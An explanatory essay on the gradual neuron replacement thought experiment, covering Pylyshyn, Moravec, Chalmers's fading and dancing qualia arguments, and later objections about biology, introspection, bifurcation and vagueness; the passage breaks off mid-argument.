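# The gradual neuron replacement thought experiment and whether the mind survives

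## What is the thought experiment, and what was it first used to show?

The gradual neuron replacement thought experiment is a scenario from the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a living person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they and the person behave as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one at a time until none are left. At the end, the person still talks, makes jokes and complains of headaches as before. The question is whether the person's mind has survived.

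The philosopher David Chalmers describes the hardware in detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Each chip has tiny converters that turn the electrical signals and chemical ions arriving at the cell into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical output. Once two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced by chips, the surgeon can remove the converters between them and join the chips by an ordinary digital link. The silicon region grows in this way, exchanging biochemical signals only at its edge, until every neuron has been replaced. If glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) turn out to matter to the processing, the surgeon replaces those too. The brain stays connected to the body throughout.

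No surgeon can do this today, but the scenario is useful because it separates what the brain's parts do from what they are made of, two things that occur together in every mind we know of.

Whether "the mind survives" is really two questions. The first is whether there is still any experience after the replacement, or only a machine that talks as if there were. The second is whether that experience, if there is any, belongs to the original patient. The answers can differ, since a brain made of chips might have experiences but be a new person who only seems to remember the patient's childhood.

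Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Substrate independence is the view that a mind needs the right organization but no particular material. Mogensen writes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that many people hold this view about consciousness. They think a conscious system could be made of anything, provided that its parts have the right causal relations to one another and to the system's inputs and outputs. A biological theory of consciousness holds instead that experience requires living or neural material as well as the right organization. Neuron replacement bears directly on this dispute because it changes the material and keeps the organization.

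### What "organization" means

Chalmers defines a system's functional organization as the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. It is specified by the number of components, the number of states each can take, and rules for how the system changes. These rules specify how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' previous states.

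A small circuit with a switch and a lamp is enough to illustrate this.

- **Components:** two, A and B.
- **States:** each is either on or off.
- **Rules:** A comes on at the next step if someone is holding the switch down and B is off now; otherwise A is off at the next step. B copies whatever state A is in now. The lamp lights at the next step if B is on now.

Start with everything off, hold the switch down, and the circuit runs like this:

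| Step | A | B | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | off | off | off |
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | off | on |
| 5 | on | off | off |

The lamp keeps flashing, two steps lit and two steps dark, as long as the switch stays down. The specification doesn't include what A and B are made of, so they could be electrical relays, neurons, or two people raising and lowering flags. If a person who follows A's rule replaces the relay that serves as A, every row of the table stays the same. The neuron replacement scenario repeats this kind of swap about a hundred billion times.

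Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same fine-grained functional organization and are in corresponding states. The second condition matters because a copy of the circuit that started two steps late follows the same rules but is doing something different at any given moment. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, who might have the same brain organization as a waking person but does not share that person's experiences.

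"Fine-grained" matters too. Suppose that someone throws away A and B and drives the lamp with a single dial that has four positions, one for each combination of A and B. With the right rules, the lamp will respond to the switch exactly as it did before. If we describe both devices coarsely, as one component with four states, they match. If we look inside, one has two interacting parts and the other has one. So identical behaviour does not guarantee identical organization at every level, and anyone who says that organization is what counts has to say which level is meant. Chalmers asks for a level fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks that in a brain the level of single neurons probably suffices. (At a very coarse level a brain has just two components, the left and right hemispheres, and a match at that level would mean little.)

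### Pylyshyn's reply to Searle

The scenario entered the debate in 1980 as a reply to the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argued against the claim that a computer with the right program would literally understand things. He imagined sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese, a language he did not know, by following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese. He concluded that no program is enough by itself for understanding.

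Searle argued that brains have "causal powers" that the program lacks. He thought these powers produce *intentionality*, the property of being about something, which beliefs, desires and similar states have, and that "only something that has the same causal powers as brains can have intentionality". He held this view even about a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could reproduce the same sequence by turning valves on water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and Searle thought it absurd that the pipes, or the man and the pipes together, would understand anything. He compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which nobody expects a computer simulation to produce.

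*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article together with commentaries from other researchers, including the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Pylyshyn began by arguing that if Searle is right, two systems can be functionally identical and still differ in causal powers, so having the same causal powers is a stricter condition than having the same function. Meaning must then depend on something about the material that no functional description captures.

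Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of the cells in your brain with integrated circuit chips, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaces. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would in all likelihood go on speaking just as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Listeners would take the sounds for words, though for you they would be noises that the circuits caused you to make.

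Pylyshyn found this view astonishing and pressed Searle to say whether the right material was cell assemblies, single neurons, protein molecules, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen. He argued that whatever level Searle picked, someone could simulate it with the "wrong" stuff. He also thought the comparison with lactation was irrelevant, because milk is a substance defined by its physical and chemical properties, and it is much less clear that referring to something can be defined that way.

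The case shows that, if Searle is right that meaning depends on the material, a person's words could lose their meaning while their conversation, and the signals passing through whatever is left of the old brain, stay exactly the same. But Pylyshyn gave no separate argument that this could not happen. He relied on the reader to find it incredible, and the case gives a reader who doesn't no reason to reject Searle's position. His word "eventually" also skips the middle of the process, so he doesn't address what a person means by "red" when half the cells are chips. Chalmers later built an argument on that middle stage.

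The case is also about meaning rather than experience. Pylyshyn wanted to keep the two apart, because he expected that people would one day be right to ascribe intentionality to robots for reasons unrelated to consciousness. His description even seems to leave an experiencing subject in place, since there is still a "you" for whom the words have become noises. Someone could accept the whole commentary without having a view on whether qualia survive.

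Searle replied in the same issue that Pylyshyn had misstated his argument, and that he himself had offered no proof that a system of circuit chips could not have intentionality. He thought it was a testable empirical question whether silicon could duplicate the electrochemical basis of intentionality, for instance in repairing a damaged brain. He claimed only that running the right program would not by itself give the chips intentionality. This fits his original article, where he allowed that Martians with a different brain chemistry might have minds.

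So Searle was committed to Pylyshyn's ending being possible for at least some replacement parts, though not to its actually happening. Here his answer looks incomplete. If two kinds of chip had the same input-output function but only one had the brain's causal powers, patients with either kind would say the same things, including "yes, I still understand you". It is hard to see what test would tell the chips apart, and Searle did not describe one.

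Another commentator, the philosopher John Haugeland, made the same point with a different example. A thin coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing, and a demon compensates by stimulating them as if the signals had got through. Haugeland held that she would still understand Chinese, although none of her neurons now had the right causal powers and the demon, who did have them, understood only English. Searle replied that her neurons kept their causal powers and only needed help. Steven Savitt returned to the demon example in the same journal in 1982, and Tom Cuda discussed a neural replacement case in 1985. Chalmers, who names Pylyshyn, Savitt and Cuda as predecessors, used the scenario to ask whether experience survives.

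### Moravec's robot surgeon

The best-known version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he presented the operation as something he expected to become possible and wanted to happen. His interest was more practical than metaphysical, because he thought machines would overtake people in every area and that moving human minds into machines was the way to keep up.

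The patient lies awake in an operating room, with the skull anaesthetized but not the brain. Beside the patient are a robot surgeon and a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but not yet programmed. The surgeon opens the skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the brain's surface. It scans the clump without harming the cells to determine their three-dimensional structure and chemical makeup. It then writes a program that models how the clump behaves and starts it on a small part of the computer. Fine wires from the edges of the clump feed the program the same inputs the neurons get, and the patient and surgeon check that the simulation is accurate.

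Next the surgeon inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. When the patient presses a button, the relays cut the clump out of the circuit and connect the simulation in its place. The patient presses the button, releases it and presses it again. "There should be no difference," Moravec writes. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the disconnected neurons and moves on to the next clump. The brain has a hundred billion neurons, so this takes about a billion rounds. At the end the surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one. On Moravec's account, the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought.

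The button lets the patient run only a weak experiment on himself or herself. If the simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the clump sent, the regions that would produce the words "something changed" receive the same input as before. The patient will therefore report no difference whether or not there is one. The button does check that the program is a good copy of the clump's function. Moravec assumed that a good copy of the function carries the experience with it, and directed his arguments at people who object that the result would be a different person.

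Moravec retold the operation in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and adapted a magazine-style article from it in *After Life* (Moravec 1989). In this version, the surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain and works downwards in layers rather than clump by clump. The patient can watch a screen that highlights any mismatch between the simulation's signals and the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they agree almost perfectly. Electrodes in the hand replace the relays. While the patient holds the button down, they override the nearby neurons and inject the simulation's output. The old layer still receives signals and reacts to them, but it has no effect on anything, and the surgeon then cuts it away.

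The ending is also grimmer than in the earlier essay, which says only that the old body "is disconnected". Here, when the hand lifts out of the empty skull, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and dark, and then opens new eyes. The procedure before the ending is much the same, but the corpse makes it harder to avoid asking who, if anyone, has died.

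Pylyshyn replaces each unit with its own chip, so the finished brain has as many separate working parts as the old one, connected in the same way. In Moravec's operation, the clumps of neurons all become programs on a single external computer. A clump's program has to match the signals that cross the clump's edges, but it need not contain a hundred parts that affect one another as the hundred neurons did. Moravec adds that the surgeon will occasionally merge several of these programs into an equivalent, more efficient one. This risks the same change as replacing A and B with the dial in the lamp circuit. The patient's behaviour would stay the same, but the fine-grained organization, which Chalmers's argument requires the surgeon to preserve, might not.

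## Why does Chalmers conclude that experience would survive?

Chalmers thinks experience would survive the replacement because of a general principle he calls organizational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization has exactly the same kind of experiences, whatever its parts are made of. So after the surgeon puts in the last chip, red should still look to the patient the way it always did.

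The principle would be false if an isomorph could lack experience altogether (absent qualia) or have experiences of a different kind from the original person's (inverted qualia). For instance, an isomorph with inverted qualia might see blue where the original person sees red, while calling the same things "red".

Some people find absent qualia obviously possible because of cases like Searle's water pipes. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China doing the work of a brain's neurons, and thought it bizarre to suppose that the crowd would have a mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. He thinks intuitions about such systems are a poor guide, so he looks instead at the stages between a brain and its copy.

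### Two kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if we can describe it without contradiction, and naturally possible if the laws of nature allow it. A stone that falls upwards is logically possible but not naturally possible.

Chalmers's principle is about natural possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow. He grants that there may be no contradiction in a silicon isomorph with no experience. In another 1995 article, *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he goes further and argues that any physical process, including those in a living brain, could without contradiction occur without experience. But we can also conceive of a world without relativity, and that is not evidence against relativity in our world. The objection that we can easily imagine a silicon person with no experience therefore does not contradict his principle.

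Mogensen points out that the principle is also conditional. If the laws of nature prevent anything but neurons and glial cells from having a brain's organization, the principle can still be true, but it will not apply to any silicon patients.

### Fading qualia

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, reduces the argument against absent qualia to two premises: if absent qualia are possible then so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not possible. A longer version makes it easier to see where someone might disagree:

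1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow a silicon isomorph of a conscious person that has no experience. Call it Robot.
2. Then they also allow a series of systems running from the person to Robot. Each system has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them have the same functional organization.
3. The person has vivid experience and Robot has none. So somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes in a single step or fades through weaker stages.
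4. The laws of nature do not allow vivid experience to vanish in a single step.
5. They do not allow experience to fade while functional organization stays the same.
6. So the supposition is false, and a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has experience.

Most of the dispute is about steps 4 and 5. Chalmers claims that denying them is very implausible, but he does not claim to prove either.

If step 4 were false, suddenly disappearing qualia would be possible, and a single neuron could make the difference between vivid experience and none. A surgeon could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. The cut-off might come when half the neurons are left, or a quarter, with nothing to explain why. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, adds that we can divide the critical component into ten or more smaller parts and replace those in turn.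 Either experience fades over these smaller replacements, which is the fading qualia case again, or it vanishes at one of them and we can divide that part again. Eventually, replacing something as small as a few molecules would have to make experience vanish.

Chalmers says no known fundamental law works like this, because in all of them one quantity depends continuously on another. This is true even in chaotic systems, where a tiny change in one quantity can produce a huge change in another. There are still cases in between where the second quantity takes intermediate values. A continuous law for experience would therefore lead to fading qualia.

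The on-off switching is less strange than it sounds. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because nobody is conscious during them. The case for step 4 therefore rests on the break in the laws and the arbitrary cut-off, the two reasons Mogensen quotes from Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

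For step 5, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, a throbbing headache and players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He then imagines Joe, a system halfway along the series, at the same game. If experience fades, Joe might see faded pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and many shades that Chalmers can tell apart might look the same to Joe. Joe might hear the crowd as a distant rumble and feel the headache as only a twinge. The details are guesses, but something like this has to happen at some stage. If the colours stayed bright and distinct until the end, they would all vanish at once, and step 4 rules that out.

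Joe has the same functional organization as the original person, so he says the same things, exclaiming at the bright uniforms and complaining about the noise. If functional organization also determines what someone judges to be true, Joe believes what he says. Although he is awake, attentive and perfectly rational, he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and cannot find out. Robot would make the same false statements, but Chalmers finds that easier to accept because Robot would have no conscious mind that could be mistaken.

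Chalmers thinks we have good evidence that people like Joe don't exist. As far as we can observe, rational conscious beings who are paying attention can generally judge their own experiences accurately. When experience fades in ordinary life, function changes too. Someone falling asleep doesn't go on believing that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog has a less rich experience of colour than we do, and it also tells fewer colours apart.

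*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* states this more generally. Colour experience varies in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three corresponding axes. Chalmers thinks that, quite generally, the structure of experience matches the structure of the information available for speech and action. The match breaks down in Joe, because his visual system still draws distinctions that are missing from his experience.

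This evidence is limited, though, because it all comes from creatures whose brains are made of living cells. Someone with a biological theory of consciousness can accept the match in those creatures but say that it no longer holds when chips replace the cells. This position is consistent, but it requires them to say that Joe could exist.

### Searle's trapped patient

Searle had already described a way for experience to fade without the patient being mistaken about it. In a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that Chalmers quotes, he asks you to imagine your experience gradually shrinking to nothing as the chips go in, while your outward behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, out of your control, say that you see a red object.

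Searle also considered that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets this case aside because such chips would not preserve the brain's functional organization, so the principle would not apply.

The trapped patient is a more serious challenge because, unlike Joe, this patient has true beliefs about what is happening. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be those beliefs. Amazement and the desire to cry out are new mental states, and unless the mind is independent of the body, something in the system must change when they appear. But the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient was thinking "Nice basketball game". Searle can hardly say that the chips produce the new states, since he doubts that silicon can produce a mind. And the neurons and chips together have the same organization as before, so the system as a whole can't account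 for the new beliefs either.

This reply looks convincing even if Searle is right that mental states depend on the brain's material. Removing that material might remove some of the patient's beliefs, but it is hard to see how it could add new ones that happened to describe the operation accurately. So someone who thinks that experience fades seems to have to accept the case of Joe, who is wrong about his own experience without knowing it.

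Chalmers extends the argument beyond silicon. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, each doing one neuron's job. They gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person is doing all the work. The result is something like Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that, if the causal organization survives in the marks on paper, the whole system has the original experiences, although the person doing the paperwork does not share them. Some readers will find this harder to believe than the case of Joe, and they can run the argument in reverse. If a person shuffling records could not give rise to a second stream of experience, then experience must have faded or vanished along the way.

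### Dancing qualia

The argument so far does not rule out inverted qualia. Suppose the silicon isomorph sees blue where the original person sees red. The systems in between might see various shades of purple. They would still have intense experiences when they reported intense ones, and would still see a difference wherever they reported one. Joe, by contrast, kept reporting distinctions that his experience had lost.

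Chalmers therefore needs a different argument, in which one person has both experiences:

1. Suppose that a person looking at an apple sees red and that the person's silicon isomorph sees blue.
2. Compare the versions of the brain in which chips have replaced 0 per cent of the system, 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent.
3. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue. So at least two neighbouring versions, A and B, have experiences different enough that someone who had both could notice the difference.
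4. A and B are physically the same except for one circuit, making up at most a tenth of the system, which is neural in A and silicon in B.
5. Install a copy of B's silicon circuit in A's head as a backup. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, but a switch determines which of them sends signals back.
6. Flip the switch.

Before the flip, the subject is A with an idle piece of silicon added, and has A's experience. After it, the subject is B with an idle piece of neural tissue left over, and so has B's experience. For simplicity, Chalmers treats the change as one from red to blue, although neighbouring stages might differ by less. If someone flips the switch back and forth, red and blue "dance" before the subject's eyes.

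The subject notices nothing when the switch is flipped, because both circuits do the same job and the rest of the brain carries on as it would have otherwise. The subject doesn't flinch, exclaim or even lose concentration for a moment. This can happen while the subject is staring at the apple with full attention, and Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an experience could change so much without the subject being able to notice.

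The switch works much like Moravec's button. Moravec let the patient press the button to check that nothing had changed, whereas Chalmers assumes that the subject will report no change and argues that it would be absurd if a large change had occurred anyway.

Chalmers adds that if dancing qualia were possible, they might be happening to all of us now. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depends on these molecular details as well as on organization, the colours we experience could be shifting all the time without our noticing. Chalmers sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should matter if these changes don't. But a biological theory offers a possible reason, since molecular turnover replaces living material with more living material. The possibility of unnoticed shifts is a bigger problem for someone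 who thinks that experience depends on the brain's exact chemistry.

### How large a circuit, and what slips through

The size of the circuit matters because it determines how many steps the replacement takes. Let *d* be the smallest difference between experiences that the subject could notice, and let *D* be the difference between the experiences at the two ends of the series. If the replacement takes *n* steps and *D* is at least *n* × *d*, some step must make a noticeable difference, because *n* unnoticeable differences would add up to less than *n* × *d*.

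With ten steps, the argument therefore works against any inversion at least ten times as large as the smallest noticeable difference, and an inversion from red to blue is easily large enough. But Chalmers admits that the argument might not work against a very mild inversion, such as one from dark red to a slightly darker red with nine shades in between, each indistinguishable from its neighbours.

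Larger circuits would mean fewer steps, so the argument would also apply to milder inversions. With only two steps, it would apply to any inversion at least twice the smallest noticeable difference. But the switch would then replace half the brain, and Chalmers concedes that flipping it might create a new person. That person might notice no change because they had never had the earlier experience. He suggests that replacing 20 or 25 per cent might be safe, but this would still not exclude inversions made up of four or five unnoticeable changes.

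A more carefully chosen circuit may work better. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, the surgeon can put that whole area on the switch, and the argument then works against any inversion large enough to notice. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* sets up the case this way from the start, with a switch that replaces only the "core neural correlate" of the experience, the part of the brain activity that makes it an experience of red and not of something else.

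Chalmers admits three other loopholes:

- **Attention:** colours at the edge of the visual field might change without the subject noticing. But they would presumably have to change back whenever the subject attended to them, which would be a very odd arrangement.
- **Speed:** a silicon brain that runs much faster than a human one can't simply exchange circuits with it. The surgeon can use a slowed-down version, so this leaves open only the possibility that a change of speed by itself inverts colours.
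- **History:** a person born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the north sees red. A switch can't change where someone was born, so the argument has no bearing on this case. But the place of birth would have to affect the twins' present experience without making any difference to their brains.

He regards all of these as coherent possibilities that we have little reason to believe in.

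### A trial with a known result

Surgeons might in principle carry out the switching experiment one day, but Chalmers thinks it would be pointless because we already know what would happen. If he were the subject, he would report a constant shade of red throughout. He would also become more convinced that organization determines experience, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute, though not a proof.

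The subject's report in the trial would not strengthen the argument, because the subject would say the same thing whether or not the experience had changed, as with Moravec's button. The argument would still rest on how implausible it is that such a large change could go unnoticed.

### What the arguments are meant to establish

In 1995, Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, even against absent qualia. If Robot has no experience, two neighbouring stages on the way to Robot must differ noticeably in how vivid their experience is. Flipping a switch between them would make the subject's experience jump from vivid to tepid and back, again without the subject noticing. Chalmers could imagine an opponent accepting Joe's fading qualia, but he called dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the change is so sudden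 and striking.

Chalmers later changed his mind and now considers fading qualia the stronger argument, according to Mogensen, who cites a note in Chalmers's book *The Character of Consciousness* (2010) but gives no reason for the change. *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from an article Chalmers published in 2010, fits the later view. There he uses gradual replacement, without any switch, to argue that experience survives. He mentions dancing qualia only to support the further claim that the experience stays the same in kind.

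Chalmers calls his 1995 arguments plausibility arguments, not proofs. He compares them to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum theory seems to leave a cat both alive and dead. It doesn't settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some do so better than others. Similarly, someone can still believe in absent qualia, but has to accept either that a case like Joe's is possible or that experience can disappear suddenly.

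If the arguments succeed, they support a law of nature that links organization to experience, but they don't show that organization without experience would be contradictory. Chalmers gives two reasons. First, fading and dancing qualia seem to make sense, however implausible they are. Second, the arguments start from the fact that human brains are conscious, which we know from observation and not from logic. So even if fading and dancing qualia turned out to be contradictory, it would follow only that if one system with a given organization has experience, every system with that organization does.

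Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. A property dualist, who thinks experience is something beyond the physical, can accept it as a law connecting two kinds of property. Chalmers takes this position in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, although he expects a more basic law to underlie it. A physicalist can accept the same link and hold that experience is itself physical. The dualist and the physicalist would still disagree about what the patient's experience is, but both could expect it to survive the operation.

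## How can the argument be resisted?

Some critics doubt that a chip could do a neuron's job, as the operation requires. Others accept that one could, but dispute Chalmers's conclusion about the patients in the middle of the series.

### Chips that can't do the job

A living neuron does more than pass signals across its synapses. It burns glucose, pumps ions, repairs itself and grows new connections. Some neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through the membranes of nearby cells, including cells they have no synapse with. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes seriously the idea that such features may be necessary for consciousness, and says a silicon copy would fall short in metabolism, chemistry and timing. Mogensen also cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016), who argues from metabolism, and Rosa Cao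 (2022), who argues that a function limits the materials that can perform it. If they are right, it may be impossible to build an isomorph of a brain from anything but cells much like ours.

Chalmers doesn't think practical obstacles defeat the argument. We already have artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason in principle why we could not have artificial neurons. Even if a silicon neuron were too big to fit, gradual replacement would still be possible between some other pairs of systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for organizational invariance to hold only for those pairs.

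Perhaps a silicon chip can't duplicate a neuron even in principle, because what a neuron does is not computable. Chalmers replies that his principle covers only isomorphs, so in that case it would not apply to silicon. This saves the principle, but a patient whose chips were imperfect copies might lose all experience, and the argument would give no reason to expect otherwise.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that critics should name the structure that the copy lacks. If that structure matters to consciousness, the copy should include it.

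This demand splits the metabolism objection into two versions. Metabolism might matter because it changes the signals a neuron sends, as when a cell that is short of energy fires less, but a chip could reproduce that effect without burning glucose. Or metabolism might matter to experience without affecting what the rest of the system does. A chip could then leave it out and the system would still be an isomorph, because Chalmers only requires enough detail to fix what the system is disposed to do. This second version grants that chips can do a neuron's job and claims that doing it isn't enough for experience.

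Ned Block takes this second position in a recent paper, which the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarizes. Computational processes in the brain play certain causal roles, and Block calls the biological processes that fill those roles "subcomputational". He thinks these processes may be necessary for consciousness. Someone could answer that they are computations too, but Block argues that if we keep looking at lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation.

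How much of a neuron's work silicon can do is still an open empirical question, and the answer determines which patients the principle covers. Block's position doesn't depend on that answer. He can accept that the operation is possible and still expect experience to be lost, but he then has to explain what happens to Joe.

### Joe's mistake

Chalmers finds it incredible that Joe, a rational being with nothing wrong with him, could fail to notice that his experience had faded. According to Mogensen, Block replies in his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses for introspection (observing his own experience) are misfiring completely. Chalmers had ruled out a malfunction because Joe is an isomorph of a healthy person, but Block objects that this begs the question.

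Block seems right about that. If experience depends on material, changing the material can break the link between experience and report without changing the organization. But Chalmers could still point out, without appealing to pathology, that we know of no clear-headed, attentive person who is this wrong about their own experience.

Blindness denial looks like a counterexample. People with Anton syndrome, which can follow damage to the brain's visual areas, insist that they can see. Chalmers accepts that they probably have no visual experience, but replies that their way of forming beliefs is impaired, and that people with such impairments might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon, whereas Joe reasons perfectly well. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still needs to explain why unnoticed blindness is so much harder to accept in Joe than in these real patients. The syndrome shows that someone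 can sincerely report sight without having it, but not that this can happen while the brain's organization stays intact.

*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, says the argument is meant to persuade someone who is unsure whether Robot, the all-silicon system at the end of the series, has experiences. Such a person doesn't take Robot's word that it does. The system one replacement short of Robot gives the same reports, and it would be odd to trust them while distrusting Robot's. We trust the original person's reports, so we could extend that trust along the series toward Robot, or extend the distrust of Robot back toward the original person. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer extending the trust.

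He also explains how Joe could make this mistake. Suppose, as a simplified model of introspection, that one module in the brain detects experiences by sending queries to other regions. The surgeon has replaced the visual region with chips, and we assume for the sake of argument that there is no longer any experience of red there. Because the chips are perfect copies, the module receives the same signal from them as it would have before. We should therefore expect Joe to conclude, wrongly, that he is seeing red.

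The same reply works against dancing qualia. Schwitzgebel compares flipping the switch to replacing a green tree with a red one and adding a device that turns the red light green before it reaches your eyes. You would mistake the tree for a green one even with excellent eyesight.

Chalmers's best answer is probably that he doesn't rely on Joe's testimony. He relies on a general link between experience and judgement, which Joe would break. Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be more elegant to treat everyone in the series alike, as conscious and accurate. But the intended reader already suspects that nature is inelegant in this respect. For that reader the argument makes doubt about silicon more costly, without giving a strong reason to abandon it. (Schwitzgebel himself accepts something like Chalmers's conclusion on other grounds. He thinks intelligent aliens probably exist in many different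 materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right one.)

The difficulty also affects the "chip test", a real experiment that the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed in 2019. Surgeons replace parts of your brain with chips, and you introspect. If your experience seems as vivid as before, you infer that the chips support consciousness, and if it seems to dwindle, you infer that they don't. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem", meaning that the people whose doubts make it necessary should doubt its results for similar reasons.

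If the chips copied the neurons perfectly, we would learn no more from the test than from Moravec's button. A report of dwindling experience would be more informative, but it would mean that the chips had changed how the brain functions. Imperfect copying, rather than the silicon itself, might then be the cause.

### Sudden loss

Chalmers rejects sudden loss mainly because it would require a break in the laws of nature. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that smooth laws can produce abrupt changes. They appeal to bifurcation, in which a small change in a parameter suddenly produces entirely new behaviour (*The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory*, The Transmitter).

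In their model, *H* measures how vivid an experience is and *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness changes over time according to this equation:

*dH/dt* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

*H* is constant when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when *H* = 0 or when *L* + *H*² − *H*⁴ = 0. The second equation gives *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2. The plus sign gives a vivid state to which *H* returns after a small disturbance, and the minus sign gives a tipping point below which *H* falls to zero. Once *L* drops below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative and both states disappear.

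| *L* | Vivid state | Tipping point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | none | none |

So as the surgeon removes neurons, vividness settles at slightly lower levels until it reaches about 0.71. After one more small step, it can settle only at zero. Sebastián and Martínez think these resting states are often what matters in describing a system, because the system spends most of its time near them.

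Mogensen replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. Even if it does, he argues, *H* passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, and nothing in the model determines whether the fall takes a millisecond or a month. Only the stability of a given value of *H* changes abruptly, and stability arguably isn't the kind of quantity Chalmers was talking about. We also can't say that experience is present only while *H* is stable, because any value above zero means that there is some experience.

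The model doesn't avoid fading either. Between *L* = 0 and *L* = −0.25, the resting level drops by almost 30 per cent while the patient keeps describing the game exactly as before. The patient is then a mild version of Joe, and briefly becomes a severe one during the final fall.

Bifurcations may well play a part in real brains. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues use one to explain activity across the cortex. But the chips would reproduce any such change in activity. For a bifurcation to make experience vanish during the replacement, it would have to depend on how much of the system is neural, even though the activity stays the same.

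Nir Aides's unpublished draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* gives the simpler example of a vase hanging from a rope. If you cut the rope one fibre at a time, at some point the vase falls and smashes. But the vase passes through every height on the way to the floor. Aides's other example, the photoelectric effect, is harder to answer. Light knocks electrons out of a metal only above a certain frequency, and an electron either leaves or stays. But the greatest energy an escaping electron can have starts at zero at the threshold and rises smoothly with frequency. If experience worked like that, it would be very faint just before it disappeared, and we would face the case of Joe again.

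### An indeterminate middle

The replacement argument can look like the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out a similar version of the replacement argument: swapping one neuron makes a negligible difference, so we can repeat the swap until the whole brain is silicon, and the person will still be conscious. This version is weak because negligible differences can add up.

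As Chalmers points out, his argument doesn't assume that one more chip can't take someone from conscious to unconscious. He allows for a continuum of cases in which experience fades, but rejects them because Joe, the person in these cases, would have to be mistaken about his own experience.

Mogensen accepts that the argument doesn't assume the heap premise, but thinks that vagueness provides a way out anyway. His reply starts from a biological theory of consciousness:

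1. Dave, the original person, is having a vivid experience of a basketball game. Suppose that this experience simply is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity, as water simply is liquid H₂O.
2. The chips keep the pattern's form and change only its material. So no patient in the series ever has a different pattern of brain activity, such as one that would amount to a faded experience.
3. "Brain activity" is a vague term. No exact proportion of neurons to chips marks the point at which a brain stops being a brain.
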